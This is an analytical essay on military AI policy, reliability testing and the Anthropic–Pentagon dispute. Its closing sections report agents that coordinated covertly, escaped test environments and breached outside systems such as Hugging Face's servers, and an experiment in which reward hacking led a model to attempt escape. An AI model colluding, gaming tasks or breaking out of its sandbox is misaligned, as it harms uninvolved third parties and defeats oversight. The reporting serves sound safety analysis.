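In a strategy memorandum, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told senior leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). Alignment here means how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. Hegseth described military AI as a race and applied this judgement across the department, although the balance of risks can differ between an email program and a targeting program.

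He ordered the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, to get the latest commercial models to users within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. The memorandum contains no instruction to leave reliability work to developers, but a 90-day test campaign would not fit into 30 days. Unless the department gets a model early, it must rely heavily on the developer's own tests or do much of its testing after soldiers have begun to use the model.

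Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to remove, along with problems in data sharing, contracting and hiring. He created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board can therefore drop tests that the department imposed on itself, but not those that Congress requires. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reported that Hegseth said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks", which they can be, although skipping a test can also create an operational risk.

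The memorandum makes the argument about government failure under the heading "Competition > Centralized Planning". Small teams are to give operators AI, collect feedback within days and update it quickly. Projects' continued funding will depend mainly on measures of use and "mission impact". Heavy use is weak evidence of reliability, since an analyst who trusts a bad model too much will use it constantly. Mission impact is a better measure, but only if someone counts the errors.

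Adoption has been fast. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude, a commercial model made by the frontier developer Anthropic, in the combat operation Epic Fury. It accessed the model through Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir.

The strategy is also in tension with the argument from expertise. Hegseth wanted models free from company rules that might limit lawful military uses, and ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic refused to loosen its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) recounts that in February 2026 the administration designated the company a "supply chain risk" and barred it from federal contracts. Anthropic has since told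 reporters that today's best systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, a warning that deserves weight if developers know their models best.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has objected to letting a private company set the military's rules. His position is consistent with relying on developers for evidence, since a company can report how its model performs and leave the decision to the government. But the government then needs its own people and tools to judge the report, and advocates of public funding want it to pay for them.

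### Michael's statement and the White House accord

Michael said in June 2026 that AI companies had a responsibility to be "careful and thoughtful" about the "weaponization potential" of their models. Military Times' *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (2026) shows that he was talking about misuse. His example was Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find exploitable flaws in software. A company could prevent all criminal misuse of such a model and still sell the army another that mislabels trucks, so his statement supports only part of the case for relying on commercial developers.

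Michael didn't want to rely entirely on the companies even to deal with misuse. He supported letting the government examine powerful models for 30 days, partly to find weaknesses in power grids and public hospitals before attackers did. President Trump had just signed an order setting up voluntary checks like this. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days of access before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

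The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, relies even more on companies. The signatories declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The accord is voluntary and one page long, and Trump called the approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

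Each company promised four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor what its models can do, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and stop them from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees repairs.

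The outside auditor could answer the complaint that developers assess their own work. But Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord establishes no government-appointed auditor and no single test method. Desai adds that it doesn't define who is qualified to audit or what counts as independence. A firm could help a developer design its controls, agree to examine only some of them, and then issue a favourable report.

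The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They may therefore hire auditors a month before they have agreed minimum standards to audit against. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. This will give the firms under audit a large say in the standards.

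The accord is also a poor substitute for military validation. It names as its priorities dangerous capabilities and models that break into systems, which are a real concern after companies' own agents did so in several incidents in 2026. But an audit of the controls on those risks does not test whether a model works reliably in military use, such as whether it recognises ambulances in snow.

### Secret failures and losses that fall on the buyer

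Commercial developers make their products reliable partly because they fear lawsuits and lost customers, and secrecy weakens both fears. Suppose a $5 million repair would prevent a failure that would cost a developer $20 million in sales if customers heard about it. The developer would make the repair if customers were sure to hear. But if the failure would happen on a classified network and had only a one in ten chance of becoming public, the expected loss would be $2 million, and the developer would skip the repair. Victims also can't sue if they never learn that a model was involved.

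Even when everyone knows about a failure, much of the loss may fall on the buyer. If a drone misses a tank, soldiers may die and the army may lose a battle, while the vendor may lose only a contract. American law can add to the imbalance. In Boyle v. United Technologies (1988), the Supreme Court protected makers of military equipment from some lawsuits over defective designs if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the maker had warned of dangers it knew about. An agency that buys a standard commercial model may not have approved such specifications, so the vendor might be more exposed to lawsuits than it would be under a custom order.

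Defenders of the commercial approach have a good answer to the problem of secrecy, which is that the government knows about failures even when the public does not. It can tell other cleared agencies, refuse to renew a contract, or write penalties into the next one. If the contract in the example made the developer pay $6 million for the failure, the $5 million repair would be worthwhile even if no other customer heard about the failure. Some industry leaders accept liability in principle. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wants companies to be legally responsible when their AI causes harm, according to Business Today's *Microsoft President calls for greater safety oversight*.

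These remedies work only if the agency notices the failure and can credibly threaten to leave. Toh and Mullins cite reports that the military was still struggling to remove Claude from mission-critical systems after the break with Anthropic. A vendor that is hard to replace has less to fear from an unhappy customer. Hegseth's strategy sensibly requires modular systems whose parts the department can replace without the main contractor's help. It is too early to know whether this will make models easy to swap in practice.

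### Both views in one government

Supporters and critics of public funding both expect companies to do profitable reliability work. They also agree that developers have the models and computing power, which is why Kraprayoon wanted companies in his public consortium. Neither side expects a commercial customer such as a bank to pay for testing AI on an enemy's new launcher. They disagree about how much useful work companies leave undone, how well officials can identify it, and whether public research money would merely displace private money.

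The Trump administration acts on both views. The Pentagon is hurrying to adopt commercial models, while DARPA's AI Forge programme pays universities to work on problems DARPA thinks industry underfunds. In July 2026 NIST launched a public platform with exclusive data for grading models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). NIST also runs a consortium on AI measurement that had grown to about 280 members before its relaunch, though FedScoop found no public record of what it had achieved. Hegseth's strategy includes Ender's Foundry, a project to speed up AI-enabled simulation, which could also give testers a place to try new systems.

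This division of labour makes sense if companies handle the faults that all customers care about and the state pays for measurement and military needs. The 30-day deadline makes the arrangement harder to sustain. If a publicly funded test takes three months, soldiers will have used the new model for two months before the result arrives.

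## The case for required testing and limits on use

A three-month test protects soldiers only if the army has to wait for the result. Some critics therefore consider research funding secondary. They want governments to refuse any system without good evidence of reliability. Others want governments to postpone or ban certain uses of AI because they think no current tool could provide good enough evidence.

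### Evidence as a condition of sale

Requiring vendors to prove that their models are reliable can create a market for tools that help them do so. Suppose five vendors each have a contract for image models that would bring $10 million in profit, but the agencies will reject any model that fails a test in snow. Each vendor has a 60 per cent chance of passing. Using the $12 million weather tool during development would raise the chance to 90 per cent, so the tool is worth $3 million to each vendor. Together they would pay up to $15 million, so its maker would need no subsidy. If the agencies also bought models that failed in snow, vendors would have little reason to pay for the tool.

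More generally, a requirement can pay for a tool when

n × Δp × V > C

where n is the number of vendors, Δp is how much the tool raises each vendor's chance of acceptance, V is what acceptance is worth to a vendor, and C is the cost of developing the tool.

When testing is required, taxpayers still bear much of the cost because vendors will raise their bids, but officials no longer have to guess which tool will work. They do have to choose the test, and vendors will look for the cheapest way to pass it. If the test always uses the same 1,000 winter photographs, a company that tunes models to those photographs will outsell one that finds real faults. Testers therefore need data that vendors have not seen and enough access to the model to find out how it fails.

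The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, an essay by a former chief AI officer of the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, proposes approving models separately for each use. Developers and the Pentagon would design the tests together and score each model under the conditions of a particular mission. A model might then be approved for sorting documents but not for choosing targets. According to the essay, the Pentagon already has a suitable standard in its directive on autonomous weapons, which requires rigorous verification, validation and realistic trials.

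According to another essay in The Cipher Brief, intelligence agencies have similar duties. They should know where their data came from and who changed it, test models with poisoned documents, and decide in advance what would make them pause or remove a tool. Officials who already depend on a tool will be tempted to explain away its failures, so they should make that decision before they start using it.

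Contract terms matter even more for countries that buy foreign models. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) calls for mandatory testing in Britain. The country relies on American technology, and some policymakers there worry about a foreign "kill switch". The British government plans to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030. If it made part of that money depend on test results, vendors would have a strong reason to buy test tools.

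### An office that can report failure

Vendors have little reason to publicise a failed test, and neither do programme managers whose careers depend on the product. In *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt and Guertin (2025) argued that someone independent must therefore run the trials. They were the two most recent directors of the Pentagon's operational test office, and wrote after the defence secretary had ordered a restructuring that they said cut the office's resources by 80 per cent.

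They worried most about false confidence. A polished demonstration or a favourable contractor's report can make a weapon look ready, they wrote, but independent trials have repeatedly exposed serious flaws that others missed. Their example was a drone that can't connect through a particular network under certain conditions. If nobody tests that combination, the fault may first appear in battle and disable the many sensors and weapons that depend on the link.

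Schmidt and Guertin also argued that cutting tests can slow adoption, because commanders hesitate to rely on a system whose limits they don't know. This would change the earlier calculation of lives lost by waiting. A drone that would save two soldiers a month saves only one every two months if commanders leave it on the ground three days in four. A six-month delay would then lose three lives instead of 12, so tests that save eight lives on average would be worthwhile. How often commanders hesitate is uncertain. The rapid use of Claude in the Iran war suggests that some will adopt a system quickly anyway.

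The former directors are naturally sympathetic to their old office, but they did not defend all its practices. They wanted continuous testing, more automation and trials by front-line units that could easily reverse a change. They also asked for sustained investment in test technology, so they saw public money as a complement to requirements. They cited Applied Intuition, which serves carmakers, as evidence that virtual testing can be a business, but warned that cars are a simpler case because military systems from many contractors must work together against an enemy who adapts.

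### Uses that should wait

Required testing assumes that a good system could pass. For some uses, critics think that no test result would be enough.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) explains that many civil society groups share this position because such weapons recognise patterns without understanding context. They may be unable to tell a child from a combatant or recognise surrender. Since 2021 the ICRC has also wanted to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict and explain.

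Better reliability tools could reduce the number of weapons that are too unpredictable to use. But they would not remove Hehir's other objection to autonomous weapons that target people, which is that a machine able to tell friend from foe could also hunt down chosen individuals or groups. Greater accuracy might make this kind of targeting easier.

Many critics would also restrict systems that leave the final decision to a person. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) describes how short decision times, large numbers of targets and authoritative-looking output encourage people to defer to the machine. According to Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*, Israeli analysts reportedly identified some 50 targets a year before they had AI and could identify up to 100 a day with it. An officer reviewing 100 targets in an eight-hour shift would have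 less than five minutes for each. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) concludes that supervision under such pressure becomes rubber-stamping.

Errors can also build up before the officer sees anything. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, describes targeting systems as several programs "chained together", each with its own flaws. One might translate an intercepted call, another identify the speaker and a third locate him. If five programs are each right 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, all five are right only about 77 per cent of the time.

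### How "assurance" can lower the standard

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) also argued that AI companies and AI safety organisations had borrowed the vocabulary of safety engineering and changed its meaning, so that a system could appear to meet military standards without meeting them. They called this "safety revisionism".

In traditional safety engineering, society first decides how much risk it will accept, and engineers then try to show that a system stays below that level. Khlaaf and Myers West traced the method to Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the wartime atomic bomb project who later worked on nuclear power. He suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of ordinary life. He thought technical experts in a democracy should measure risks and leave elected institutions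 to decide which are acceptable.

Engineers can turn such limits into safety integrity levels. At the lowest level, a protective function may fail on 1 to 10 per cent of the occasions when someone needs it, compared with no more than 0.01 per cent at the highest. The drone's model, which missed 70 of 1,000 vehicles, would fall within the lowest level if each miss counted as a failure. Showing that a model met the highest level would take about 30,000 trials without a miss.

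A safety case is an assurance case for the claim that a system stays within an agreed limit on risk. Khlaaf and Myers West objected that Google DeepMind, a frontier developer, described setting a "robustness target" on the basis of a safety case. The target should be set first, since the safety case is meant to show that the system meets it. They also criticised companies for promising that models would not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or giving a probability.

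They found the same problem with "red-teaming". In computer security, a red team stages an attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to it. AI companies often use the term for asking a model many provocative questions and then adjusting its safeguards. Suppose the drone's vendor reports that its model passed red-teaming and scored well on general benchmarks. An official may think the vendor has met a demanding military standard, although nobody has checked whether the model recognises ambulances in snow. Aviation authorities, by comparison, certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than using a general test for all vehicles.

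The warning about misleading labels is sound, and a buyer can act on it by asking what use, environment and acceptable failure rate each claim is based on. The criticism that companies reversed the proper order is weaker, because a developer can reasonably work out how strong a safeguard must be by reasoning about the harm it has to prevent. The more serious problem is that the company also decides how much harm is acceptable.

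Khlaaf and Myers West would give that decision to bodies that include legislators, judges and civil society, and would keep existing military standards. They acknowledged that agreeing on limits could take years or decades, which implies a long wait for the most dangerous uses. They did not specify an error rate at which an AI targeting system would become acceptable.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

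In early 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, argued that one use of the model should wait. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the defence department had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

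Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to mass surveillance mainly because he considered it incompatible with democratic values, and to autonomous weapons largely because of concerns about reliability. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (26 February 2026), he accepted that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but wrote that current frontier systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them and that the necessary guardrails did not exist. In remarks broadcast by WBUR (2026), he said developers had not solved a "basic unpredictability" in AI models.

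Amodei said Anthropic offered to work with the department on research to make the systems more reliable, but the department did not accept. In his statement, he did not give an error rate for Claude or say what rate would be low enough, so it is hard to judge what the research would have had to achieve for Anthropic to drop its objection.

Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had met Amodei two days earlier. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the government, to obtain Claude without the restrictions.

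Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth wrote that his department "must have full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose". Both men presented the dispute as being about who commands the armed forces. In their posts, neither man mentioned the research offer or claimed that Claude was reliable enough to control a weapon.

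The department's supporters make a serious point about planning. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, went further in a memo of 2 March, warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors.

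On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. Anthropic had shown, without rebuttal, that it could not alter or shut down a model after delivery. The department and its cloud providers tested every new Claude model before approving it, and the government did not explain in its record why those tests would miss a hidden bias. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If the department's tests can't find a hidden restriction in Claude, they probably can't find one in a rival's model either.

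On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result, ruling 2–1 for the department under another law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that this law covers manipulation of a product by "any person", while the law in the California case covers sabotage by an adversary. The majority held that manipulation included training restrictions into Claude, even with no bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company's openly declared safety limits.

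The judges' findings about Anthropic's control are easier to reconcile than their rulings, because the company can't change a model the department already has but can train new limits into the next one. Testers could measure the risk that new limits pose by giving each new model lawful orders and counting how often it refuses.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case. Meanwhile, the September ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work.

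Advocates of restraint drew different lessons. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats the rejection of Anthropic's limits as a sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to maintain meaningful safeguards. Khlaaf thinks attention to one company's "red lines" hides the larger problem that generative AI is too inaccurate for targeting, even when a person approves the target. She says its accuracy is often around 50 per cent, although any such figure depends heavily on the task. Anthropic's limits did not cover this use. Claude helped generate and prioritise targets during the Iran war, according to War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*.

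The dispute also shows the weakness of relying on a vendor's restraint, since the department can turn to a competitor that accepts its terms. A legal requirement would apply to every vendor.

### Missing tools, rivals and human error

No vendor can meet a requirement if the necessary tool does not exist. A company might try to invent one and sell it to every vendor, but it won't take the risk if it expects officials to waive the rule when everyone fails. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board can already waive many of the department's own tests. Schmidt and Guertin reported that few projects had shown how to use simulated models for true operational testing in changing battle conditions. Governments may therefore have to fund research on the hardest problems before they can enforce a requirement.

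Advocates of restraint accept that the tools are missing and conclude that armed forces should not use AI systems yet. Their position is consistent, but a testing requirement that no system can meet is a ban in practice. A government that wants a ban should say so, because vendors and commanders will otherwise spend years trying to pass the tests.

Supporters of faster adoption reply that an enemy may not wait. In July 2026 a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, reportedly the first documented case of its kind in that war, according to War on the Rocks' article on Britain. Khlaaf and Myers West answer that the United States developed its nuclear safety standards during an arms race, and that a rushed system gives enemies more to attack. Their answer is persuasive for a system that often fails, but weaker when the alternative is no defence at all, as it might be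 against a drone swarm too fast for human gunners.

Automated air defences offer a compromise for such cases. They can fire without human approval, but only within narrow limits that people set in advance. A government could allow autonomous fire against incoming missiles and still forbid it against people.

Older machines and people also make mistakes. In 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted the alarm because he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, and he refused to report it as confirmed. The incident shows that conventional systems can fail badly and that a person with time to think can catch the error.

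A US strike that hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 168 people suggests that keeping people in charge is not enough to prevent a disaster. Reports blamed outdated data and a failure of oversight. The United States has not disclosed whether AI was involved, so the strike is poor evidence about AI's reliability.

Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a safety standard because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. A commander who must choose between an analyst and a model can hardly avoid comparing them, but error rates alone can mislead. Suppose tired analysts mislabel five ambulances in 100, while the model mislabels three. The analysts' mistakes may be scattered over many days and places, and a colleague may catch some of them. If the model fails whenever snow covers an ambulance's markings, every drone that uses it could misidentify the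 same convoy.

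## Do companies invest too little in reliability?

How much reliability work a state should pay for depends on what companies would do without its money. Outsiders have only indirect evidence of this, because developers disclose little. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, companies built over 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, but they no longer disclose the size of the training data or the length of training for several of the largest systems, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A company that keeps such basic facts secret is unlikely to publish what it spent on testing.

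### What would count as evidence

A company invests too little in reliability if spending another dollar on it would prevent more than a dollar of damage, so a small budget alone does not prove underinvestment. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on AI, including $10 million on testing. If another $1 million of testing would prevent $3 million of damage to the company, its customers and everyone else, the developer tests too little. If it would prevent only $500,000 of damage, the developer already tests enough, even though testing is only 1% of its AI spending.

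Good evidence that companies invest too little would be a case where one skipped cheap work that would have spared outsiders a large loss. It would also help to find customers who want a tool that nobody sells, or to learn whether private research rises or falls when a government funds more research. The share of effort that companies devote to reliability is weaker evidence, but it is the easiest to collect.

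### Research papers

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 count, covers all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences had accepted since 2019. A language model classified 2,328 of them, or 4.2 per cent, as AI safety based on their titles and abstracts. The share rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026, although one of the three conferences had not yet taken place that year.

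The 8.3 per cent leaves out much work relevant to reliability, because this definition of safety puts papers on truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI in a separate class. It includes 657 papers on interpretability over the whole period and 298 on adversarial robustness. Some newer subjects had few papers: 53 on monitoring, 45 on the safety of systems made of several agents, and nine on "control", the study of how to limit the damage an untrustworthy model can do.

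Companies took part in only a small fraction of this work. Google DeepMind researchers helped write 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI researchers 74 and Anthropic researchers 51. Together, these papers make up at most a tenth of the total. Most of the recent growth came from researchers with no detected link to a known safety organisation or funder. Philanthropy supports some of the rest. The acknowledgements in 120 papers name Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, while only ten name the next most active philanthropic funder.

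A much broader count gives a similar result. Figures in *AI safety*, by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, imply that about 56,000 English-language articles on AI safety appeared between 2019 and 2024. The ten most prolific companies contributed to at most 1,800 of them, or about 3 per cent. Microsoft contributed to 326, IBM to 241 and the German engineering company Bosch to 93. American institutions contributed to 21 per cent of the articles and Chinese institutions to 12 per cent, but Chinese output grew by 365 per cent over the period and American output by 66 per cent. Britain had 2,471 articles and France 1,159. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported an older Georgetown estimate that safety made up 2 per cent of AI research. The American data in that estimate ended in 2021, so it is a poor guide to the present.

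Counting papers can't show how much companies invest in reliability. A developer may spend $50 million on security and publish nothing, because a description of its defences would help attackers. Counts of conference papers also leave out the work that developers publish on their own websites.

### What developers publish

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), an analysis on a personal website, covers 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, all published by the end of 2025. It used a language model to classify each work as safety research or not, based on its title. The share of safety work was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic, despite Anthropic's reputation as the most safety-minded of the three. Anthropic's share may have fallen only because the company began to write more about its products.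 The method also gives a short post the same weight as a year's research.

The content of recent publications is more informative than their number. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises. For each exercise, either models had cheated on it in earlier training or reviewers had found that they could. In simulations, the trained model then tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Rival developers can use this finding for free. The theory of underprovision predicts that companies will do too little of this research, not none, and Anthropic had its own reason to learn why its models misbehaved.

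The same post suggests that competition makes thorough checking harder. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training exercises faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of the exercises in use. The company paid for this repair itself, since bad exercises produce bad models. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* also says that it must "quickly and dramatically improve" its preparedness in areas including security and safeguards. That admission is useful, but it does not show that the company needs a subsidy to reach its goals.

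### The market for AI assurance

Some companies sell evidence of reliability. The UK government estimated that 524 firms in Britain supplied AI assurance, such as audits, tests and certification. Whittaker's *AI assurance* reports that 84 of these specialised in it, up from 17 in an earlier count. The 524 firms employed about 12,600 people and produced £1.01 billion in gross value added, roughly sales minus the cost of bought-in goods and services. *What is AI assurance?*, from BCS, the British professional body for computing, attributes about £360 million of that to the specialists.

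For comparison, the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* put the gross value added of the whole British AI sector at £11.8 billion and its revenue at £23.9 billion. Assurance would then be worth about 9 per cent as much as the sector. This ratio is rough because the two studies may define their sectors differently, but businesses clearly pay for assurance. The figures don't separate technical testing from advice on policies and paperwork.

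Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* still concluded that supply and demand were both below their potential. It named four barriers: buyers who know less than sellers, benefits that spill over to others, uncertainty about the future of AI, and failure to coordinate. This is the most direct claim in the market data that too little assurance is provided, but it rests on interviews and economic theory rather than a measurement of unmet demand.

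Forecasts of the market's size don't measure the shortage either. Frontier Economics projected £6.53 billion by 2035 if recent growth continued, while techUK's *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step* put the potential at nearly £19 billion under the right conditions. techUK is a trade body whose members would benefit from that growth. More usefully, it observes that assurance has no agreed standard of competence and no professional body, which makes it hard for buyers to tell good testers from bad ones.

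### Public budgets beside private investment

Public budgets for testing look small next to private ones. Irregular, an Israeli company that tests frontier models, raised $80 million in one funding round, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'*. That is eight times the annual budget of NIST's AI testing centre. The UK AI Security Institute's budget is about the size of that round, and less than 0.3 per cent of what the British AI sector earned in 2024.

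These comparisons are suggestive at most. A funding round may have to last for years, and much private AI money pays for chips, data centres and sales staff, which a test library doesn't need. If $2 million buys all the winter footage an air force can use, it makes no difference whether the industry spends $2 billion or $200 billion on models. The ratio is informative only if spending more on models creates more to test, as it does when companies release new models every few months.

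### Does public defence research displace private research?

Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) found in *The Intellectual Spoils of War* that companies increase their own research spending when a government pays for more research. If companies cut their spending instead, public money would achieve little. The researchers compared privately funded research in each industry, across the mostly rich countries of the OECD, with the government research money that the industry had received earlier. They also studied individual French companies.

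A simple comparison could mislead, because governments may choose to fund industries that are already growing. The three economists therefore used the defence research money each industry could be expected to receive when its country's total military research budget changed. Wars and politics drive much of that change. When the total rises, an industry that usually receives a large share, such as aerospace, gains more than others whatever its commercial prospects. Many of the changes came after 2001, when defence research budgets rose sharply in several countries.

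Moretti and his co-authors found that a 10 per cent increase in government-funded research led to a 5 to 6 per cent increase in privately funded research. In an industry with $100 million of public research and $200 million of private research, another $10 million of public money would lead companies to spend an extra $10 million to $12 million. ITIF (2019), an American technology policy institute, reports that the 2019 version of the study gave 4.3 per cent, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Moretti and his co-authors also found that companies employed more researchers, so the extra spending did not just raise the pay of existing ones.

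The result is hard to apply to AI. If a government spent $100 million on AI research and companies spent $20 billion, the same percentages would imply that $10 million of public money attracts at least $1 billion. That is unrealistic, because the estimate is an average across established industries and becomes unreliable when private spending is so much larger than public spending. The estimate also covers research of all kinds, and an AI company might respond to a public programme on reliable targeting by making its model more capable but no more reliable.

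Defence spending can also draw effort away from fields with weak links to the military. According to *The Green Peace Dividend* (2024), a jump in military spending reduced environmental patents by about 10 per cent for a year or so, even as innovation overall increased. This finding may not apply as strongly to AI testing, because it concerns all military spending, not just research, and AI testing has much closer ties to defence than environmental technology does. Still, a large military programme on AI hacking could hire people who would otherwise work on defences.

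Moretti and his co-authors give officials good reason to doubt that public research simply replaces private research, but they don't show that companies were spending too little on research before the public funding.

### Agents that left their tests in 2026

The 2026 test incidents come closer to showing that. Several developers' agents reached other organisations' computers during tests of the models' hacking ability. To measure that ability accurately, the testers had switched off or reduced the safeguards that customers normally get.

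The largest known case is the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to work alone began leaving messages for one another on 12 May. In late May, an internal team noticed some of this activity and unauthorised internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but staff on duty decided the test could continue. In July, the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also reached a customer of the cloud company Modal and a user's account at another service. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced a breach.

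OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or products. It did suffer an intrusion into its research systems and costly delays, but much of the harm fell on companies that had no part in the test.

OpenAI already had software that monitors a model's written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the software after it knew what to look for. In a later experiment, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with ordinary ChatGPT instructions and controls. Part of the problem was harder to fix, because the agents escaped through previously unknown software flaws.

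The test also encouraged the behaviour. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. An agent that could not solve its task had an incentive to look for the answer elsewhere. Checking whether each task was solvable would have been a small effort compared with the damage.

Anthropic had a similar gap. In spring 2026 it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, partly to protect its models and its customers' data. It later admitted that this effort had not covered evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had entered real systems in three incidents because an outside tester had mistakenly left internet access open. Anthropic had relied largely on one protection, the test environment's settings.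 Both companies protected their products better than they protected third parties from their tests. The theory of third-party harm predicts this, although ordinary mistakes could have the same result.

Hiring a specialist tester did not solve the problem. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all disclosed incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure and said the company had fixed the fault within a day. If he is right, a precaution that took no more than a day would have prevented harm to outsiders. Irregular had $80 million from investors, so lack of money is an unlikely explanation.

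Public testers have had trouble too. In *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, Abdullahi (2026) reported on tests in which researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Anthropic and OpenAI agents access to real outside systems. The institute has no product to sell, so commercial pressure can't fully explain such incidents.

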